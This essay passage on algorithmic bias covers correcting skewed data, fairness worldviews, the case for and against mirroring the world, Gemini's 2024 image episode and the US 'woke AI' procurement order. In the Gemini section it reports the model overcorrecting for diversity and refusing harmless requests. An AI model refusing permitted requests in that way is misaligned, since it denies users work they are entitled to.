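Collecting better data avoids most of these assumptions. For example, in *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and found that Microsoft's product misclassified 21% of darker-skinned women. Microsoft then expanded its training data and changed the classifier, and a second audit, published in 2019, found an error rate of 1.5% for the same group. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of them. This suggests that Microsoft's product improved in response to the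 first audit, and not simply because the whole industry had progressed. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the new pictures from that of the new classifier, and both audits used the same test photographs.

New data have to come from a better process, as when clearer instructions drew counts and positions out of people who write captions.

Generating data is cheaper than collecting it. Shahbazi and colleagues describe FairGAN, a system that learns from a dataset and produces artificial records designed to make a classifier treat groups more equally. Equal treatment and accuracy about the world are different goals, which coincide only if the groups are alike in the relevant respect.

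A generator that learned only from the 200 records in the weighting example would also reproduce their faults. If 50% of the people in those records are vaccinated instead of 30%, about 50% of 10,000 artificial people will be too. The artificial records make the sample look larger without adding any information about the group, and they can distort later models that train on them.

Synthetic data can still help a model make better use of real examples. Ira Ktena and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 that adding generated images to real ones made classifiers more accurate for underrepresented groups in three kinds of medical imaging, especially on data from new settings. The main problem there was that the models had been trained on too few cases. There is no comparable reason to expect synthetic data to reveal illnesses that doctors never diagnosed.

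Documentation can make a correction possible, even though it doesn't change the data. The analyst who deleted theft reports without an exact address left 540 for district A and 180 for district B. A note that 90% of A's reports and 60% of B's remained after the deletion would let anyone recover the original counts of 600 and 300.

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to standard questions about who collected it, how, and what is missing. Karen Boyd tested the idea in a 2021 study of 23 machine learning engineers who worked with a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who had a datasheet raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. The study was small and measured what the engineers noticed, not whether datasheets lead to more accurate models.

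### Ranges instead of single numbers

When there is no second source and no assumption worth defending, an analyst can still work out which answers the record rules out. From the record alone, the default rate for the 200 loan applicants could be anywhere between 2.5% and 52.5%. An assumption about the rejected half narrowed the range to between 5% and 15%. Readers who find such an assumption too strict can substitute their own.

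A record with no cases also sets an upper limit on an event's rate. Basiri and Brunsdon recall the "rule of three": if an event never occurs among n people, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. For 1,000 people chosen at random, the upper limit is 0.3%. They add that n should be the effective sample size. If selection has reduced that to 10, the limit is about 30%, so the empty record is only weak evidence that the event is rare.

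When an assumption fails in a known direction, the estimate can still serve as a bound. Shanmugam and colleagues consider what happens if people in the group that suffers more violence are also more likely to be victims than people in the other group with the same symptoms. The true ratio is then their estimate multiplied by the factor by which that likelihood differs, so their estimate of 2.44 for Medicaid patients would be too low. The bound is less useful when the estimate is close to 1, because the error can change which group appears to suffer more violence. With a true ratio of 1.2 and a factor of 1.5, the method would return 0.8 and identify the wrong group.

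Sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation over a range of assumptions to see when the conclusion changes. Liao and Naghizadeh cite a 2020 framework that does this for the fairness of models trained on faulty labels. In a simple version for the theft record, district A has more thefts than B only if its reporting rate is less than twice B's, so which district is more dangerous depends on the ratio of their reporting rates.

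Suppose the best available surveys put the reporting rate between 50% and 70% in A and between 25% and 40% in B. A then had between 857 and 1,200 thefts and B between 750 and 1,200, so either could have had more. But across these ranges B's share of the thefts is between 38% and 58%, which would give it between 11.5 and 17.5 of the city's 30 patrols. The uncorrected record gives it 10. The police can therefore tell that B should have more patrols, though not exactly how many.

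## When the data are accurate and the world is unjust

Suppose the police in the invented city knew exactly how many thefts happened in each district. Their data would have no statistical bias, but people could still object to how a model used the data. If one district has more theft because the city neglected it for decades, an accurate model will show the results of that neglect, and decisions based on the model may add to the harm. Whether the model is biased depends partly on what "biased" means.

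### Bias as departure from a norm

*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) describes bias as a systematic deviation from some norm or standard. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a similar account of bias in general. On this view, the claim that a model is biased is incomplete until someone specifies the norm from which the model deviates.

Fazelpour and Danks use the example of a university that predicts which students will succeed. If racism at the university holds some students back, accurate data will show that these students succeed less often, and a model trained on the data will predict the same. The predictions are unbiased relative to a norm of accuracy but may be badly biased relative to a moral norm, especially if the university uses them to decide whom to admit. If a developer raised those students' predicted chances to what they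 would be without the racism, the model might satisfy the moral norm but fail the norm of accuracy.

Accuracy has to be measured against something. Fazelpour and Danks compare predictions with past data, so by their standard a model that corrected a faulty record would be statistically biased. Mitchell and colleagues compare the data with the world, which would make the same correction an improvement.

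On this account, any model can be called biased, because every model departs from some norm. The charge is a serious criticism only if the model ought to meet that norm, and people who agree on all the facts about a model can still disagree about whether it should.

### Two worldviews

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, who distinguished the construct space from the observed space, also described two assumptions people make about how these spaces are related. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the record shows people roughly as they are, so recorded differences between groups are real. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in the quantity that matters, so recorded differences between them are distortions.

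*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) puts this formally. Let Y′ be the true outcome, such as whether someone reoffends, Y the recorded outcome and Z the person's group. The first worldview is that Y′ = Y. The second is that Y′ is independent of Z, so knowing a person's group would not help predict the true outcome.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for 600 jobs at a company and take a test that ranks people correctly within each group. The test is passed by 400 people in group A and 200 in group B. If the scores accurately reflect ability in both groups, the company should hire the 600 who passed. If the groups are equally able, group B's scores are too low, and the company could hire the best 300 from each group without hiring anyone who can't do the job.

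The test results are the same in both cases, and either policy does damage if its assumption is false. If the difference is real, hiring 300 from each group means turning away 100 able people from A and hiring 100 people from B who can't do the work. If the groups are equally able, hiring only those who passed gives A twice as many jobs as B for no good reason.

Statistical parity means accepting the same share of each group. American hiring guidelines issued in 1978 contain a looser version, the four-fifths rule, under which an employer may be liable for discrimination if one group's hiring rate is less than 80% of another's. In the example, hiring those who passed gives rates of 40% and 20%, a ratio of 50%.

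Evidence often bears on the choice of worldview, as the laboratory tests did in the health-spending study and as victim surveys do for police records, although *Avoiding Disparity Amplification* argues that people have to assume something because Y′ usually can't be measured. Both worldviews can also be false at once. The groups might differ, but by half as much as the test results suggest. The real difference can even be larger than the recorded one, as it would be if police were less likely to arrest offenders from the group that offends more.

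### Unequal measurement and unequal lives

"We're all equal" can mean that groups have the same abilities now, or that they would have had the same abilities if their members had grown up in equal circumstances. Friedler and colleagues allowed both readings because the mathematics is the same for both. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* objects that the second reading misdescribes what people are trying to do, because a socially conscious bank manager doesn't lend to people according to how solvent they would have been if class did not exist.

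*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) separates the two readings by adding a stage. People are born with some potential, their lives turn it into actual abilities, and somebody then measures those abilities. Measurement bias enters at the last step, while what the paper calls "life's bias" enters earlier, when differences in schooling, money or connections lead people with equal potential to develop different abilities.

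The philosopher Reuben Binns gives an example in which women have a worse record of repaying loans than men. One possible reason is that lenders let men pay late without recording it as a failure. Another is that women are more often single parents and so have more trouble repaying. The first is measurement bias and the second is life's bias, but the bank's files could look the same in both cases.

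The right remedy depends on why women look riskier on paper. If lenders have been hiding men's late payments, lending equally to women needn't cause any extra defaults. If the reason is single parenthood, the same policy gives some women loans they can't repay, and a default can leave them worse off than a refusal would have. Cheaper childcare or longer repayment periods would deal with that cause more directly.

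Life's bias is close to what Mitchell and colleagues call societal bias, but it isn't always unjust. Some philosophers think parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this gives the children an advantage. Extra medical spending on a population with a high rate of a genetic disease is also a form of life's bias, and most people would call it fair. Deciding which inequalities are unjust therefore takes a theory of justice as well as facts about how they arose.

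### The case for mirroring the world

One argument for leaving an accurate model alone has four premises.

1. People use a model's output as information about the world.
2. Accurate information serves them better than inaccurate information.
3. Adjusting an accurate model to reflect a fairer world makes its output less accurate.
4. Developers have no special authority to decide what a fairer world would look like.

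So they should let the model mirror the world as it is. People who care about injustice also have reason to accept the second premise, because they need accurate figures to find injustice. Fazelpour and Danks mention researchers who use algorithmic bias as a signal of unnoticed social problems.

Many models produce decisions, or scores that lead directly to decisions, and a decision can be wrong even if every fact behind it is right. In 2016 Amazon chose the neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery with a data-driven system that it said considered efficiency and cost. According to an investigation, White people were more than twice as likely as Black people to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. In an essay on algorithmic fairness, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suspects that the system picked up the effects of segregation and unequal incomes. If so, its cost estimates may have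 been accurate, but he still considers the result unjust because it perpetuated those inequalities.

The fourth premise also counts against mirroring, because a developer who wants only to mirror the world still has to choose what the model will predict. A university can define student success as first-year grades, second-year grades or salary after graduation. Fazelpour and Danks point out that if minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, using first-year grades as the measure of success in admissions would disadvantage them more than using second-year grades. This would be true even if both sets of grades were recorded perfectly.

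### The case against mirroring

The opposing argument starts from the injustice.

1. Some accurately recorded differences between groups result from injustice.
2. If a model mirrors these differences, decisions based on it will disadvantage the people whom the injustice has already harmed.
3. It is wrong to disadvantage people because of circumstances for which they are not responsible.

On this argument, a model should not reproduce group differences caused by injustice. Unjust life's bias would call for the same remedy as unequal measurement, because people are no more responsible for growing up poor than for a clerk's mistake. Hertweck and colleagues work out the rule that seems to follow, which is that decisions should satisfy statistical parity if groups have equal potential and either bad measurement or injustice has made them look different.

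They then describe a case in which the second premise is false. A severe disorder is equally likely in every group unless the mother breathes certain pollutants during pregnancy. Because of discrimination, mothers in one group more often live near the factories that emit these pollutants. A treatment before birth cures the disorder but causes regular migraines, and a test perfectly identifies who needs the treatment.

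Suppose 20 of 1,000 pregnancies in the polluted neighbourhoods are affected and 10 of 1,000 elsewhere. The perfect test leads doctors to treat 20 in the first group and 10 in the second, which violates parity. To equalize the rates, doctors would have to leave affected children untreated or treat healthy children and give them migraines. Everyone is better off with the accurate test, including the people harmed by the injustice. The difference between the groups is unjust, and hiding it from the doctors would make its effects worse.

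The argument against mirroring therefore holds only for some uses. It is most convincing when a low prediction leads someone to withhold a benefit, as in university admissions. If the university used the same predictions to decide who gets extra tutoring, the students it had treated unfairly would be the first to get help.

Hertweck and colleagues also describe a case where parity seems right although nobody has done anything unjust. After a flood, a rescue service sends drones where they are likely to save the most people, which is the crowded city. One group lives mostly in the city and the other mostly in the suburbs, so people in the first group are ten times as likely to be rescued. The researchers think everyone has an equal claim to rescue, and that the service should accept saving somewhat fewer people to make the chances more equal. They admit this example is less conclusive than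 the medical one, and someone who wants to save as many lives as possible will reject their conclusion. But if they are right, deciding whether a model should reproduce a difference requires asking how its predictions will affect people, as well as whether an injustice caused the difference.

### A forecast, a hiring tool and a picture of a doctor

A labour-market forecast should describe the world as it is. Suppose discrimination keeps women's employment at 60% in a region where 70% of men have jobs. A government budgeting for unemployment benefits needs the 60% figure. If the forecast used 70% because women's employment ought to match men's, the government would set aside too little money, and unemployed women would be among those who suffered.

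Baumann describes a system that Austria's public employment service used to score job seekers on their employment prospects. It gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. These groups may well have had worse prospects, in which case the scores accurately reflected the labour market. But poor prospects could equally be a reason to give someone more support. To justify giving less, the service would need evidence that support helps these people less, and a forecast of who will find work doesn't provide it.

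A hiring tool is harder to judge. Hertweck and colleagues imagine applicants for a sales job from two groups with equal potential. One group has less money, so its members more often had to take odd jobs while others did unpaid internships, and they are now less skilled at selling. An accurate tool will recommend fewer of them. The employer has a legitimate interest in hiring people who can already sell. But the people it rejects lose the chance to gain experience, so the next set of accurate records may show a wider gap. Training new staff, or giving more weight to potential than to experience, would cost the employer something, and people disagree about how much of that cost it should bear for an injustice it didn't cause.

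The same data can suit one use and be wrong for another. The Gradient discusses word embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words. In these embeddings, men's names are closer than women's names to words about careers. Removing that association would ruin the research of a scholar who studies how novels have portrayed men and women. But a company that uses the embeddings to score how "professional" a résumé sounds may mark women down because of their names.

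It is less clear what mirroring would mean for an image generator. Someone who asks for "a doctor" has not specified a country or decade. Suppose 40% of doctors in the user's country are women. A single picture of a man or a woman can't be inaccurate, because both men and women are doctors. But if 1,000 such requests produce 1,000 men, the pictures as a whole misrepresent the profession. Producing 400 women would match the user's country, but matching the world would require a different number.

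A developer might also choose 500, to avoid suggesting that medicine is a man's job. Little accuracy is lost, because hardly anyone uses an image generator to estimate the share of women in medicine. Repeated images may still affect what people believe, though the effect was modest in the experiment with Google image searches. The developer has this freedom only because the request leaves so much open, and would have much less if the request were for the doctors at a particular hospital in 1890.

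### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini applied a correction that ignored that difference. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that users found Gemini's new feature for generating pictures of people produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after the feature launched.

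The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", according to passages quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. In a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable".

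Each request picks out its own target population in the world distribution. For "a doctor", that population is large and varied, and a model trained on lopsided web images may show too little of its variety. For "a German soldier in 1943", the population is narrow, and the share of Black soldiers in it is close to zero. Google's tuning pushed the pictures for both kinds of request in the same direction. This may have made the pictures more accurate for requests like "a doctor", but it made them less accurate for requests like "a German soldier in 1943".

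The episode is good evidence that a crude correction can produce falsehoods, but weaker evidence against correcting images at all, because a correction that accounted for the user's request would not have changed the soldiers.

### The federal order on "woke AI"

The episode later influenced American policy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its first example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of Vikings, the Pope and America's founders in pictures. The order doesn't name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* links the example to Gemini and to Meta's Imagine.

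The order allows federal agencies to buy only large language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate responses to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not regulate what companies sell to other buyers.

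These principles resemble the argument for mirroring, but they can conflict with each other. The order's account of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". In the earlier example, women hold 30% of the jobs in an occupation but appear in 15% of the images. A developer who adjusts an image generator until women appear in 30% of its pictures has manipulated sexual representation and made the output more accurate. The adjustment seems desirable under the truth-seeking principle but objectionable under the order's account of DEI.

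The order's binding rules also don't clearly cover its main example, because the order defines a large language model as one that generates "natural-language responses". The Office of Management and Budget's later guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), tells agencies to apply it, "where practicable", to tools that generate images or voices.

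That guidance, dated 11 December 2025, is mostly rules about paperwork. Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, resources for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. They may ask for more, such as results from tests comparing a model's answers to paired prompts on political topics. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance does not bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the guidance reads like the rules for any high-risk contract and uses the word "woke" only when giving the order's title.

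As of December 2026, the order is in force, and agencies are carrying it out in different ways. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued a contract clause that became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reports that the clause omits most of an earlier draft's references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and must supply documents about the principles on request. The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, welcomed the cuts and said they reflect how unworkable the requirement is. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could call almost any content ideological.

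According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon followed on 20 October with a memo in which it called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and provided model contract language. Military buyers can adapt that language to the risks of each purchase.

### When realism copies a distorted record

Models frequently misrepresent the world, although people who oppose correcting them often say that their output simply shows how things are. The association between women and youth is stronger in online images than in the American workforce, and Oakland's police records made drug crime look far more concentrated than a health survey implied. In these cases the record is more skewed than the world, so anyone who wants a model's output to match the world should want a correction.

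A record can also show a difference where none exists. Fazelpour and Danks note that if a measure of student success depends partly on informal assessments by prejudiced staff, the data may rank one student above another who performed equally well. If the university then gives the higher-scoring student more opportunities, a real difference in performance may follow. Later records would show that difference accurately, and somebody could cite them as proof that the first scores were right.

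But accuracy does not justify corrections that go further than the evidence. In the occupation where women hold 30% of the jobs, accuracy is a reason to raise their share of the pictures to 30%. Raising it to 50% needs a different justification, such as the wish to avoid reinforcing a stereotype. When developers describe both steps as "removing bias", they make the increase to 30% look more political than it is, and they make the further increase to 50% look like a factual correction.

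### Do a model's statistics matter?

Narayanan thinks this debate focuses on the wrong thing. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". In his view, fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including the officials who use the algorithm, the rules they follow and the opportunities to appeal. No fairness formula can settle how far a company should go to make up for past injustice, which is a question for democratic politics.

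Narayanan asks readers to imagine that COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, had shown no racial disparity. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed audits for bias, but he knows of none that has let independent researchers check whether it predicts job performance. One video interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that scored people at random would treat all groups alike on average and pass a test of statistical parity, but it would be useless for hiring.

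He also cites a study of Kentucky, where introducing risk scores benefited White defendants more than Black ones. The scores were no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion had been. The difference arose because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, which an audit of the scores alone would have missed.

These examples show that a model's statistics are not enough, but the statistics can still be informative. Narayanan's complaint about hiring tools centres on whether they predict job performance, which is a statistical question. Researchers found the problem in Kentucky by measuring who benefited. Narayanan also accepts that fairness measures can serve as diagnostics and may alert people to discrimination in the wider system. He lists successes, which he considers rare, where evidence of bias led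 to changes. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women, and a British police force changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

The health care algorithm is evidence for both sides. Comparing patients' scores with their health exposed a problem that no one had noticed, and changing what the algorithm predicted greatly reduced it. But this only showed that the scores improved. Finding out whether patients became healthier would require following them through the programme, which is the kind of research Narayanan wants more of.

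His essay is about systems that make decisions, and its argument applies less directly to image generators. People see a generator's pictures directly, with no judge or case worker in between, so the share of women among the doctors it depicts is already part of what the system does to people. But finding out how much those pictures change what people believe or do requires experiments on people.
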